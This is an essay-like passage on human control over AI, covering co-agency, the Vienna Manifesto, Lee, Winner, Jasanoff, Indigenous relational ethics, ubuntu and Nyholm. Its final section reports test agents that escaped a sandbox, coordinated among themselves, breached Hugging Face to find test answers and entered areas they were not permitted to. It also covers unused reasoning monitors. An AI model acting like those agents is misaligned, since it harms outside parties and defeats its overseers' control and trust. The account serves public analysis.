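The work also takes time. If a nurse needed ten minutes to read a record and phone a physician, 21 patients a day would take three and a half hours, and Duke's nurses did this alongside their other duties. Royer argues that hospitals should pay properly for such expertise. Elish and Watkins' argument supports this, because if recognition brought only thanks, the nurses would have more work for the same pay. A hospital that included those hours in the cost of the system might decide that a cheaper tool or another nurse was a better use of the money.

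Lawyers may object that co-agency blurs legal duties and so brings back the problem of many hands. Suppose the system flags a patient at noon. The nurse waits an hour for a test result, the physician is busy with a resuscitation until two, and the patient dies. Kropp and Renner recognise the danger that everyone in such a network will assume somebody else is responsible.

They call individual responsibility indispensable but offer no definitive answer on how to organise it. Duke's procedure suggests part of an answer. The nurse had to review the record and call the physician, who had to decide, so each had a separate duty within a shared task. The procedure would also need to name someone for the nurse to call when the physician could not answer. Kropp and Renner consider the organisation's decision to introduce AI the decisive moment, which is a good reason to hold the hospital responsible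 if it never named that person.

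## The Vienna Manifesto and the question of who steers technology

People can control a particular system without controlling the direction that technology takes. Every driver in a city may fully control their own car, even though nobody ever decided that the city should depend on cars. Duke's nurses could get Sepsis Watch changed, and a bank's directors can refuse a scoring program, but neither group has much say over what kinds of AI the industry develops next.

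### What the Manifesto asks for

The *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) is mainly about the direction technology takes. International researchers drew it up at a workshop at TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna, according to the Vienna Business Agency. It has 32 authors, many of them computer scientists at European universities. The first two are Hannes Werthner of TU Wien and Edward Lee, a software engineer and professor at Berkeley. Helga Nowotny, a scholar of science and technology studies and former president of the European Research Council, also took part. More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to TU Wien.

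Werthner, Lee and their co-authors worried about monopolies on the web, online extremism, surveillance and the loss of privacy. They wrote that people must shape technologies to fit human values and needs, "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans". They called this programme *digital humanism*.

The manifesto ends with 11 principles, about half of which concern research and education. Others are more directly about control. Under these, people must continue to make any decision that could affect human rights, and automated systems should only support them. Regulators should act against technology monopolies, a remedy that Koulu found missing from the European Commission's plans. Lawmakers should make effective rules based on broad public debate.

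The Manifesto also says that "we experience the co-evolution of technology and humankind". In a co-evolution each side shapes the other, so it is odd to demand that technologies stop shaping humans. Digital humanists still hold both views. *Key statements and conclusions from DigHum2025* (2025) rejects technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow, but also calls for technologies and social institutions to co-evolve. The two views are compatible if people can influence a process they do not fully direct. It is harder to say how much they can influence it, and the Manifesto's second author has given the most pessimistic answer.

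### Lee's objection from inside the movement

Lee wrote *Are We Losing Control?* as a contribution to digital humanism. He answers no, because "We never had control". He asks who "we" could be, since the idea of 7.8 billion people controlling anything together is absurd, and what control could mean if every turn of the steering wheel changes the road ahead.

Lee thinks most people believe in what he calls *digital creationism*, the idea that a technology results from top-down design in which someone deliberately chose every feature. He believed this about his own software for most of his 40-year career. He now compares that belief to being proud of a bag of groceries, as though the shopper had also grown the food and built the roads. Programmers depend on languages, libraries and tools that other people made, and Lee thinks these influence a program more than the programmer's own decisions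 do. In his view, technology develops by variation and selection. Engineers supply the mutations, and the culture around them largely determines which mutations spread.

In *Are We In Control?* (2024), an updated version written after the release of ChatGPT, Lee argues that even if every deliberate design decision were ethical, there would be little assurance of avoiding bad outcomes. He also slightly softens his answer to the title question, saying that we are "not really" in control.

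Lee therefore doubts several remedies that the Manifesto supports. Keeping a human in the loop may not help if the machine influences what that human decides. Teaching ethics to engineers will not be enough. Breaking up monopolies could make things worse, because more companies would produce more mutations. He would rather "nudge" the process with incentives, penalties and public education, and with laws on how people use technology as well as how companies design it.

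### Fishing boats and a video app

Lee's main illustration comes from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about fishing boats in Brittany. Boatbuilders copy existing boats, and a badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so only the good ones last long enough to be copied. The boats can improve over generations even if no builder understands why a particular hull works. Alain concluded that "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". Lee suggests that teenagers may similarly have fashioned Facebook more than its engineers did.

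An invented video app shows how this could happen. Its users watch for an average of 40 minutes a day. Every month the engineers test ten small changes to how it recommends videos and keep the two that lengthen viewing most, each by 1 per cent. After a year, 24 changes have raised the average to about 51 minutes. Some of them favour videos that make people angry, which lengthen viewing because angry viewers stay to argue in the comments. No engineer intended this, and each can truthfully say that their own change made little difference.

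The example supports Lee's claim that decent people can produce a bad result that none of them wanted, but it doesn't show that nobody was in control. Unlike the sea, which has no purposes, someone at the company decided to keep whatever changes lengthened viewing. That choice gave the company some control over the app, just as a dog breeder who can't design a dog's legs still chooses which dogs to breed. If the company had instead kept the changes that users were still glad of a week later, the same engineers' tinkering would have led to a different app.

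Lee could reply that the company is subject to selection too. A rival that holds its viewers for longer sells more advertising, so a more considerate company may go out of business. This version of his argument is stronger because it explains why directors as well as engineers may feel they have no choice. But a law that applied to every video company would change what they need to do to survive. The incentives and penalties Lee proposes work this way, and using them is a form of control, though an indirect and imprecise one. He compares technology to a supertanker that gentle nudging can redirect, but somebody has to choose the new course.

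In slides from 2022, also titled *Are We In Control?*, Lee acknowledges another weakness in the comparison with the sea. Users are the sea on which technology sails, but technology also shapes this sea, whereas fishing boats don't alter the waves that test them. An app can change its users' habits until they prefer what it offers, so its popularity is poor evidence that they would have chosen it before their habits changed.

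### Winner and Collingridge

Long before Lee, the political theorist Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, examined the idea that technology is out of control. He objected that supporters of evolutionary theories of technology begin with categories that leave no room for free, conscious human agents and then conclude that humans hardly matter. But he did not think people were in control either. He described *technological drift*, in which people adopt many innovations for narrow reasons and the innovations interact in ways nobody anticipated. Technologies then set the conditions of people's lives much as laws do, but without the debate that precedes a law. Winner called this "somnambulism", or sleepwalking.

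One of Winner's examples, taken from a study by Pertti Pelto, is the arrival of snowmobiles in the 1960s among the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. The herders chose snowmobiles because they made the annual roundup faster, but they did not choose the effects that followed and could only adapt to them. They no longer needed to stay with the animals through the winter, so tame reindeer became wild. The herds shrank, possibly because being chased by the machines strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and maintain snowmobiles, and some had to sell their animals. A highly egalitarian community very quickly became unequal.

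The snowmobiles illustrate the dilemma in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), that people learn what a technology does only when it has become hard to change. A Skolt herder could easily have gone back to skis after the first winter but had little reason to. By the time the reasons were obvious, the tame reindeer were gone. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer technologies that they can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong, and he did not conclude that control is impossible.

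Winner saw that this delay also causes a political problem. In a democracy, people are supposed to organise to defend their interests, but people harmed by a new technology may not discover the harm until they can do little except ask for compensation. He was sceptical that more research and better forecasts would solve this.

Collingridge's dilemma is less severe for anyone who learns of a technology's effects early. Long before the public noticed, the video company would see in its own tests that angry videos were spreading, and it could then reverse the changes in an afternoon. The company might therefore avoid the dilemma even if society as a whole faced it.

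### Mühlhoff on who benefits

Rainer Mühlhoff, a German philosopher, wants AI ethics to pay much more attention to such differences in power. In his *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), he describes AI as a global industrial development driven by large capital interests, and the term "AI" itself as a point where business and government interests meet. He wants people to ask who will benefit from a technology, who will gain power, who is heard and which business model is behind it. He would rather align the companies that build and use AI systems, by which he means regulating them democratically, and has little interest in aligning the systems themselves with human values.

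Mühlhoff and Lee both think that ethicists focus too much on individual choices and overlook patterns that emerge from many people's behaviour. Both also say that users help make AI what it is. Mühlhoff treats AI as an assemblage of people and machines, as Suchman and Weber do with weapons. But he rejects any suggestion that this is part of an "evolutionary journey" beyond the human, and he insists that seeing the larger pattern must not lead anyone to blame the victims or absolve the perpetrators.

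Lee comes close to doing this. He writes that Facebook's users share the blame with Mark Zuckerberg for distorted elections, and even for the software's design, since a different design might have emerged if they had been willing to pay. The video app's viewers also contributed to the result by watching, but only the company could see the totals and change what it selected for. If responsibility should match control, as it should for the operator of a test car, the company bears far more of it than the viewers do.

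Another example from Lee's 2022 slides shows how his questions differ from Mühlhoff's. In 2018 an AI-generated portrait by the group Obvious sold at Christie's for $432,500. It relied on a technique associated with the researcher Ian Goodfellow, and Robbie Barrat had made software of this kind freely available online. Lee asks who the artist is, and there may be no single answer. It is much easier to find out who received the money. Mühlhoff's questions are mostly of this second kind, so people can often answer them even when a technology's origins are too complicated to trace.

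Still, a company can profit from a development that it neither planned nor could have stopped. Mühlhoff says he favours the assemblage view because it opens up a critical perspective, not because it is truer. That is a weakness when the dispute is about facts. An investigator can use his approach to decide where to look, but needs documents and witnesses to establish whether the video company's managers knew about the angry videos. The same kind of evidence matters to people who want to slow AI development, because they assume that a few companies and governments could do it.

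### Jasanoff's four questions

In *Technologies of Humility*, Sheila Jasanoff (2003), from whom Koulu took the phrase "pretensions of control", proposed a way for societies to make decisions without pretending to more control than they have. She uses "technologies" to mean methods and institutional habits of thought. She says governments have put their ingenuity into "technologies of hubris", such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. Experts who use these methods tend to concentrate on known risks and become overconfident. They can exclude people who don't express their objections in the experts' terms, and they find it hard to absorb challenges to their assumptions. Toxicologists, for example, have refined their tests of single chemicals, although people are usually exposed to several at once.

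Jasanoff would keep the predictive methods and add others that start from the limits of prediction. She suggests that these address framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. That means the public and experts should ask together what the purpose is, who will be hurt, who benefits, and how anyone can know.

Driverless taxis in California in 2026 are a useful test, although Jasanoff did not write about them. If regulators frame the problem as bad human driving, they will ask whether the taxis crash less often than people do. If they frame it as the difficulty of getting around a city without a car, they also have to compare the taxis with better buses, and taxis that crash far less often than people could still do badly in that comparison.

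Jasanoff objects that risk analysts, when they assess vulnerability, sort people into groups and treat them as passive. A wheelchair user who has to go into the road where the pavement is broken knows about a danger that a car's designers may have missed. The residents of Tempe could presumably have told Uber's designers that people cross outside crosswalks.

Self-driving cars also distribute gains and losses among people who will never be in a crash. Taxi drivers may lose their income, while blind passengers may be able to travel alone for the first time. The company that runs the cars collects the fares and the camera recordings. Jasanoff wants people to discuss such matters early in research and development, because governments often use ethics committees at the end of the process to reassure the public.

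Learning is difficult because people can interpret the same experience in different ways. After a rear-end collision, the taxi company may blame the driver behind for carelessness, while that driver may blame the taxi for braking needlessly. Institutions also see only what their procedures allow. California's new police notices cover only broken traffic rules, so a taxi that legally holds up a bus for ten minutes produces no notice.

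Alfred Nordmann's *Epistemological Luddism* (2021) explains that Winner asked his students to go a week without a technology they depended on and write down what happened. It might help if a city similarly suspended the taxis for a week and asked residents what they missed and what improved.

### What her approach would change

Jasanoff's approach would mainly change who takes part and when. She points out that reforms to increase public participation have left out the stages at which companies design and develop their products. Under her approach, bus passengers, taxi drivers and disabled residents would discuss the purpose of driverless taxis before companies bought thousands of cars. They could not foresee the effects much better than the experts, so they would not escape Collingridge's dilemma. But they could ask for a small trial that is easy to reverse, and agree in advance on what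 would count as failure.

One of her examples shows that outsiders can sometimes stop a technology early. In 1998 a cotton seed company patented a technique for making crops produce sterile seed, so that farmers would have to buy new seed each season. Rumours spread that Monsanto would acquire the company. An activist group, the Rural Advancement Foundation International, named the technique the "Terminator" and campaigned against it worldwide. Monsanto backed down while the product was still years from the market. The example counts against Lee's claim that we never had control, although stopping one product is much easier than steering a whole industry.

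Jasanoff's questions do not settle who decides when well-informed people disagree. The taxi drivers and the blind passengers may understand each other perfectly and still want opposite things. Green would give the final decision to the public or an elected body, but Jasanoff does not say who should have the power to refuse. If nobody has that power, a taxi company could attend every meeting, answer all four questions and still launch its cars as planned. Jasanoff describes her four topics as "pebbles thrown into a pond, with untested force and unforeseeable ripples", and warns that participation can come too late and that greater openness sometimes makes a conflict worse.

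## "Making Kin with the Machines" and ethics that start from relationship

Jasanoff wanted more people to take part in decisions about technology. In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) ask whether machines should be included too. They propose treating AI systems as possible relatives, alongside the animals, plants and stones that many Indigenous peoples already count as kin. They therefore doubt two parts of the premise of human control: that people are separate from the machines they direct, and that directing them is good.

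The essay responded to "Resisting Reduction", a 2017 manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Ito criticised people who think that computers will eventually simulate the world and solve its problems. He wrote that everything is interconnected, and he wanted technology to serve human flourishing. Lewis and colleagues replied that Indigenous people have said for millennia that everything is interconnected. They found it odd, given that belief, to make the well-being of one species the goal. Mark Ryan later made a similar criticism of human-centred AI.

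Jason Edward Lewis, who teaches computation arts in Montreal, wrote "Making Kin with the Machines" with three co-authors. Each co-author wrote a part that draws on the thought of a different people, and they say they do not speak for those peoples. The three disagree with one another more than the shared title suggests.

### Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota answers

Noelani Arista, a historian at the University of Hawaiʻi, begins with a Hawaiian story. The sky father and the maker of the stars had a stillborn child, Hāloa, and the first taro plant grew from his buried body. A second child took his name, and the elder brother, as taro, fed him and every generation since. Hawaiians still avoid arguing when poi, made from taro, is on the table.

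Arista takes two ideas from this tradition, *pono* and *mana*. *Pono* means what is correct and balanced, and people can judge it only by the health of land and people together. A company that doubled its profits with a new AI service would fail this test if its data centre drained the valley's water. *Mana* is power, life force or prestige. Arista argues that AI, which its makers imagine as a tool or a slave, adds to its developers' mana and wealth, and so upsets the balance among people as well as between people and machines.

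Archer Pechawis writes as a Plains Cree person. The Cree language sorts things into animate and inanimate, and some things can change category. Certain toys are inanimate until a child plays with them, and a record player is animate while a television set is not. When Pechawis asked Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, about AI as kin, Goulet immediately turned to forms of address, such as the word for a younger sibling. Goulet would accept an AI into his own circle but would treat it differently, just as he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

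At a dinner party in early 2018, Pechawis raised the idea with mostly Native friends from several nations, and most opposed it, some vehemently. One guest wrote afterwards that AI had already advanced as "exploitative, capitalist technology". Pechawis calls such concerns valid. He is worried about powerful systems that work for governments and corporations, with the values that fostered genocide against Indigenous peoples, and not about a rogue superintelligence. He therefore wants Indigenous people to build AI, with programming languages grounded in their own ways of understanding. He concedes that they would build only a tiny share of the world's AI, since they are about 5 per cent of the population in Canada and 2 per cent in the United States. He also suggests teaching advanced systems Indigenous languages and welcoming them into the culture, but this assumes a conscious AI, which nobody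 has yet shown to exist.

The artist Suzanne Kite draws on Lakota thought, in which stones are ancestors who can speak and want to help. People can address the spirits in other beings but cannot create spirits, so an engineer could not give an AI one, though it might already have one. The usual question of whether a machine is clever enough to deserve consideration is therefore irrelevant to her. AI consists of metals and minerals as well as code, so anyone who has a relationship with an AI also has one with the mines these materials come from. Kite draws the idea that relationships rest on reciprocity from the *huŋká* ceremony, in which two people become relatives and the person who asks for it should be ready to give away everything they own.

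The three would ask different questions of a company with a new chatbot. Arista would ask whose power it increases. Pechawis would ask whose values its makers put into it, and a Cree community might still refuse it as kin. Kite would ask what the company gave back to the places its hardware came from. Only Pechawis's question about kinship depends much on the machine's inner nature, so a reader who thinks chatbots have no minds can reject his speculation and still accept most of what the other two ask.

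### From the essay to seven guidelines

Lewis and colleagues did not know whether such different frameworks could become general guidelines. The following year, they tried to develop some at two workshops in Honolulu, with 35 invited participants from communities in New Zealand, Australia, North America, the Pacific and elsewhere. The workshops led to *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis, 2020), an edited collection of guidelines, essays, poems and prototypes. "Protocol" means the customary rules for starting and maintaining a relationship with, for example, a grandparent or a river.

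The seven guidelines cover locality, reciprocity, accountability to communities, governance, the cultural nature of computing, the ethics of the whole supply chain, and communities' control of their own data. The collection leaves each community to decide whether an AI has a place in its circle, and what that place is. One of its themes uses the Anishinaabe word *skabe*, which means a helper at ceremonies, to describe a middle way between treating the machine as a slave and as a tyrant.

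Another theme is "hardware and software sovereignty", which the participants explain as "asserting control over the AI systems that we are using". They wanted this control for communities that had rarely had any, and to use it to carry out their responsibilities. Such control is compatible with kinship, since people often have authority over relatives they love, but it makes the proposal less of an alternative to human control than the word "kin" implies.

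At the second workshop, a group of five Indigenous participants built a prototype app called Hua Kiʻi, which recognises an object through a phone's camera and gives its name in Hawaiian. They had never worked in an all-Indigenous team before. They consulted language keepers from the start, and found that the existing software was designed around other ways of using language and that some digital dictionaries contained errors from colonial times.

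Later research includes a 2025 paper by Lewis, Hēmi Whaanga and Yolgörmez and a 2025 systematic review of work on Indigenous peoples and AI, both listed in the University of Waikato's *Indigenous AI*. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, Tiribelli (2026) argues that initiatives promising AI "for people" rely mainly on Western ideas of a person and so fail to address harms to Indigenous peoples, values and identities.

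### One guideline worked through

Under the sixth guideline, designers should judge every part of an AI system, from how people take its materials from the earth to how those materials return there. The guideline's core ethic is to do no harm. Kite's contribution to the volume shows how somemight follow it. She pairs each step for building a Lakota sweat lodge in a "Good Way" with a step for building a computer. The lodge builder first serves as an apprentice, establishes that the community needs a lodge, and offers tobacco for each willow taken. Corey Stover, who worked on the text with her, says that builders must sometimes look elsewhere for willows so as not to destroy "an entire family".

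Suppose a Lakota language school plans to buy 30 tablets for an app like Hua Kiʻi. It first consults elders and people who know about computing and mining, then asks whether it needs the tablets. Of the 30 pupils, 22 already have phones that could run the app, so it needs only 8. The school repairs 8 old tablets that a nearby office is replacing, which requires no new mining for the tablets themselves. It tells the families what the devices are for and makes a teacher responsible for getting them repaired and eventually recycled. In an ordinary purchase, the school would probably have skipped most of these questions, and asking them saved it money.

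Then the school learns that the app sends each photograph to a distant data centre. It cannot find out where the metals in those computers came from or who was hurt in getting them. It could use a smaller program that runs on the tablet, but the pupils would learn fewer words because it recognises only 300 objects instead of 5,000. Under a strict rule of doing no harm, the school would choose the small program, or perhaps no app at all, since the old tablets contain mined metals too. But passing knowledge between generations is also a goal of the guidelines, and under their own terms none of them ranks above another, so the school has to decide for itself how to weigh the harm against teaching the language.

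Kite accepts the strict conclusion, at least as a goal. She writes that nobody can make AI ethically until its physical parts are made ethically, and she wants devices that eventually need no mined material. Probably no AI system on the market meets that standard, so the guideline is a poor test for choosing between two products. But it does draw attention to miners, whom Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not mention.

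### Ubuntu and the people harmed

Other relational accounts don't extend kinship to machines. The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi starts by asking what makes someone a person. In the abstract quoted in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, he writes that the development of AI has depended on the traditional Western answer, which is rationality. By that standard, a machine that reasons well seems close to being a person, and people whom the powerful consider less rational may hardly count as persons.

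*Ubuntu*, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa, holds that a person is a person through other people. Wright's *Research summary* (2020) explains that, for Mhlambi, how people try to uphold their relations with others marks them as persons. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Mhlambi concludes that the harms of automated decisions are fundamentally violations of this relational personhood.

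Suppose the bank's scoring program refuses a woman a loan because many people in her street have defaulted, and its prediction about her is as accurate as such predictions can be. Someone concerned only with accuracy would have no objection. On an ubuntu view, the bank may still have wronged her, because it used her neighbours' records to shut her out and nobody there dealt with her as a person. But ubuntu gives the bank no way to decide how many unpaid loans it should accept to treat people better.

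University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) finds this gap in much of the literature. Writers describe a problem with AI, contrast it with ubuntu, and assert ubuntu's promise without showing how it changes an ethical decision. The case of the accurate refusal partly answers that criticism, because ubuntu changes what counts as a wrong there, but it leaves the decision largely open.

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, also draws on ubuntu and wants to move from rationality to relationships. But her 2021 account starts with the people whom algorithms harm most. She objects that most remedies for algorithmic injustice are technical and do not put these people at the centre. *Against Relationality*, a response to her paper, quotes her charge that the rationalist position creates a "veneer of objectivity" over historical inequalities. She wants designers to understand why a pattern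 exists before they predict from it, and she describes ethics in data science as more a habit than a method.

At the bank, this would mean talking to refused applicants before adjusting the program. The bank might learn that many of them are paid in cash and have no records to score, so a fairer formula would not help them, but a different kind of loan might. Some harms are hard to find by talking to applicants. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, the bias against women appeared only when researchers compared hundreds of choices. A woman who was refused could not have seen it in her own case, so the bank would also need statistics.

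Kite would ask what people owe to the materials in the bank's computers, and Pechawis might wonder whether an advanced successor to the program could be a relative. For Mhlambi and Birhane, by contrast, the program matters because of what it does to relations between people. Their accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Mhlambi offers a theory of what a person is, while Birhane says whose experience should come first.

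### Is control good?

Most criticism in the earlier cases concerned whether people have control. The philosopher Sven Nyholm asked in 2022 whether they should always want it.

He first analyzes the idea of control, which can be more or less direct and more or less robust when conditions change. It also has several dimensions: whether a thing follows a person's values or instructions, and whether the person can understand it, monitor it, intervene, and change or stop it. Different people may have these kinds of control over the same thing. For example, an elderly man might rent a humanlike robot to help with his medicines. He gives it instructions, his daughter receives its daily reports, and the manufacturer can update it or switch it off. Nobody entirely understands why it does what it does, and each of the three has only partial control.

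Nyholm then observes that people value control differently depending on what they control. Many philosophers consider self-control good in itself, as part of virtue, autonomy or dignity. Control over another person is usually bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. So control over an AI system might be good in itself if the system is an extension of its user, who pursues their own goals through it, but bad if the AI were a person or represented one.

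Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, so his argument relies mostly on what controlling them represents. If the old man's robot looks and behaves like a woman and obeys his every order, the arrangement resembles one person owning another, even though the robot itself can't be wronged. But giving up control could be dangerous, especially when medicines are involved. Nyholm calls this a control dilemma. He suggests not building humanlike robots without a strong reason, such as the one for Kaspar, a therapy robot that researchers have used with autistic children. Failing that, people could control such robots in a way that shows they find doing so distasteful.

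Daniela Vacek, another philosopher, replied in 2023 that people want considerable control over complicated things, but hardly anyone wants complete control. Even a jealous partner does not try to dictate how often someone blinks, and a machine would lose most of its usefulness if a person dictated its every action. She adds that considerable control over others is often acceptable, within limits set by the person's role. A teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in class but may not force a friendship on them, and the head of a research team may insist that members work on the project but has no say over their religion. The old man's family could likewise make sure that the robot is safe and does its job, but should not make it utter slurs or hurt someone.

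Vacek is surely right about complete control, and she shows that Nyholm's principle about other people was too broad. Her comparison with work is weaker. An employee agrees to the job, is paid for it and can resign, and a teacher restrains pupils partly for their own good. The robot has none of these protections. If it has no mind, it doesn't need them, but a humanlike worker who can never resign still looks rather like a servant. Whether that resemblance matters depends on how it affects people, for example whether the man's grandchildren learn to order their own carers around. Vacek also raises this possibility, which researchers could study.

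Software may raise the same problem as humanlike robots. Vacek mentions users of the companion chatbot Replika who suffered something like heartbreak after an update in 2023. A program can evidently seem like a person in conversation, although Nyholm prefers programs to humanlike robots because he expects them to look less like persons.

Lewis and colleagues share Nyholm's dislike of anything that resembles slavery, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Nyholm would make AI less like a person so that people can control it with a clear conscience. Kite fears that anyone willing to enslave one kind of thing will find reasons to enslave others, so for her, making an obedient machine less like a person would not remove the problem.

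### The companies behind the machine

In 2020 Birhane and the design researcher Jelle van Dijk argued against the idea of robot rights. In their view robots cannot have rights, because they are artefacts through which people act on each other. They argued that debating what people owe to robots distracts from biased systems, worker exploitation and loss of privacy, which mainly harm the least privileged. It also lets the people who design, sell and deploy the machines avoid responsibility. The argument also applies to kinship with machines, and the rented robot shows how much harm such a relationship could do.

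Suppose the robot gives the man a double dose of heart medicine and he ends up in hospital. The manufacturer, which has always called the robot a companion that "grows with your family", now says that the man and the robot had developed their own routine, which makes the failure look like a misunderstanding between partners. When a regulator wants to withdraw the model, owners protest that the state is taking away a member of the household. The manufacturer can meanwhile raise the rent, and the man will pay it to keep what he regards as a relative. Nobody asks about the workers who labelled the robot's training videos for low pay. The manufacturer had more control than anyone over the design and the updates, but the language of relationship has moved attention from it to the robot and the man, who could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure he had little power to prevent.

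The writers on kinship have several replies. Pechawis printed his dinner guest's objection and largely agreed with it, and Arista complains that AI enriches its developers. For Kite, a relationship with the robot would include the miners and the manufacturer, so it would add obligations. In most families, too, kinship makes people more answerable for each other. A mother whose small son breaks a neighbour's window has to pay for it, and a manufacturer that took kinship seriously would likewise have to answer for the damage its machines do.

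Mhlambi directly connects his criticism to corporate power. He helped draft the manifesto of a movement to decolonise AI, which Stanford HAI describes as a response to technology monopolies. Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, argues that relational and communal values may directly oppose companies' basic reasons for adopting AI. Birhane's own ethics is relational, so she objects to treating the machine as a party to the relationship, not to relational ethics itself.

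These replies show that the authors did not intend to protect companies, but a company could still use the idea that way. A manufacturer can adopt the warmth of kinship and ignore the gift-giving, much as companies can call a product human-centred without changing it. The 2020 guidelines leave some room for this because the third requires "AI systems" to be responsible and accountable to communities, although only the people who build and run a system can explain a decision or pay compensation. Koulu had criticised European policymakers for the same wording. If the guideline named the developer, a company would find it harder to shift responsibility to the system, and the authors would lose nothing they care about.

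People disagree about who should count as responsible. *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South* reports the criticism that analytic accounts of accountability focus on individual actors inside Western companies and rest on the assumption that everyone involved has equal standing. The patient and the manufacturer do not have equal standing, but to get compensation the patient still needs the name of a responsible party, a contract and a court that can enforce its judgment, so he also needs the analytic account.

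### When relatives disagree

Relationships do not prevent conflict, and relational proposals for AI offer little guidance on how to settle it. Suppose a woman dies and leaves 400 hours of recordings in an endangered language. One daughter wants to train a speech program on them so that children can practise. The other says their mother told some of these stories only to family. Under the seventh guideline, the community must control its data, but both daughters belong to the community and can appeal to the guideline.

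In an interview excerpted by Berkman Klein Center (2020), Mhlambi says that a process which seeks fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow. But that's fine." A slow process may be fine for the daughters, unless the last fluent speakers who could correct the program are in their eighties. Birhane advises putting the most affected people first, but that doesn't help when both sides are affected.

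The authors could fairly answer that communities already settle such disputes through elders, ceremony or councils, and that a general procedure written at a workshop would override the local protocols they want to protect. This is a good answer for the two daughters, but it doesn't help against an outside company that has already copied the recordings and doesn't recognise the community's ways of settling disputes. The guideline specifies who should have the right to refuse, which Jasanoff's four questions do not, but a community would need a law or a contract to make the company comply.

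In a short story in the 2020 volume, the engineer Michael Running Wolf imagines what enforcement might look like. Hawaiʻi has regained its independence, and every visitor must use an AI guide called Kuanoʻo. The state penalises the use of languages other than Hawaiian in most public places and uses social credit scores to encourage respect for Hawaiian culture. A people whose language colonial governments suppressed has reasons to dream of such a system. But it uses a machine to control visitors closely, and they too would need a procedure for challenging scores they thought unfair.

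## The AI agent breaches of 2026 and the dispute over loss of control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. The people at OpenAI who could have stopped the agents did not know that an attack was under way, whereas Uber's operator and Duke's physicians each had a machine in front of them that they could overrule.

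Many people called the breaches a loss of control, but they drew different conclusions from them. Safety researchers took them as a warning that human control over AI will not last. Scholars in science and technology studies had already objected to stories about machines that escape their makers, because such stories leave out the companies that build and run the machines.

### What the companies disclosed

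The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission. |
| 5 July | After the agents cause an outage, OpenAI's security staff open an investigation. They fix the faults they find, and the tests resume. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents are active inside Hugging Face's systems. |
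| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity with the intrusion. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats: the volume of logs was very large, some activity went unrecorded, and the investigators used other AI agents to help examine the data.

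The known damage was limited, and the agents were apparently looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

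The accounts differ on who found the problem. OpenAI (2026) first wrote that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and that OpenAI's security team had also discovered it internally. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk OpenAI gave in August that the company learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI could have noticed something wrong on its network without knowing what its agents had done elsewhere. On either account, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it.

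OpenAI also overlooked or did not act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) cites a September report by independent investigators that the agents had probed Hugging Face weeks before the main attack. The company had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

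Afterwards, OpenAI shut down the research model mainly responsible, delayed some training and extended its monitoring. Anthropic, Meta and Google made comparable disclosures. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

### Why "misconfiguration" explains only part of it

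Calling a test misconfigured assumes that control was available and somebody set it up wrongly. On this view, the engineers regain control once they correct the setting. This is a reasonable account of some failures, but a wrong setting can explain how an agent got out of a test environment without explaining why it acted as it did afterwards.

OpenAI had tested the environment before its own breach, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. The company did not describe the breach as a simple mistake in the settings. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, it concluded that the breach was as much a failure of *alignment* (the agents did not pursue the goals their makers intended) as of security. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Agents rarely gave up on such tasks, and some looked for answers in places they had no permission to enter.

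The state of California blames OpenAI rather than the settings or the agents. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safeguards. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", whereas OpenAI had written of "dangerous actions that no human directed". The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

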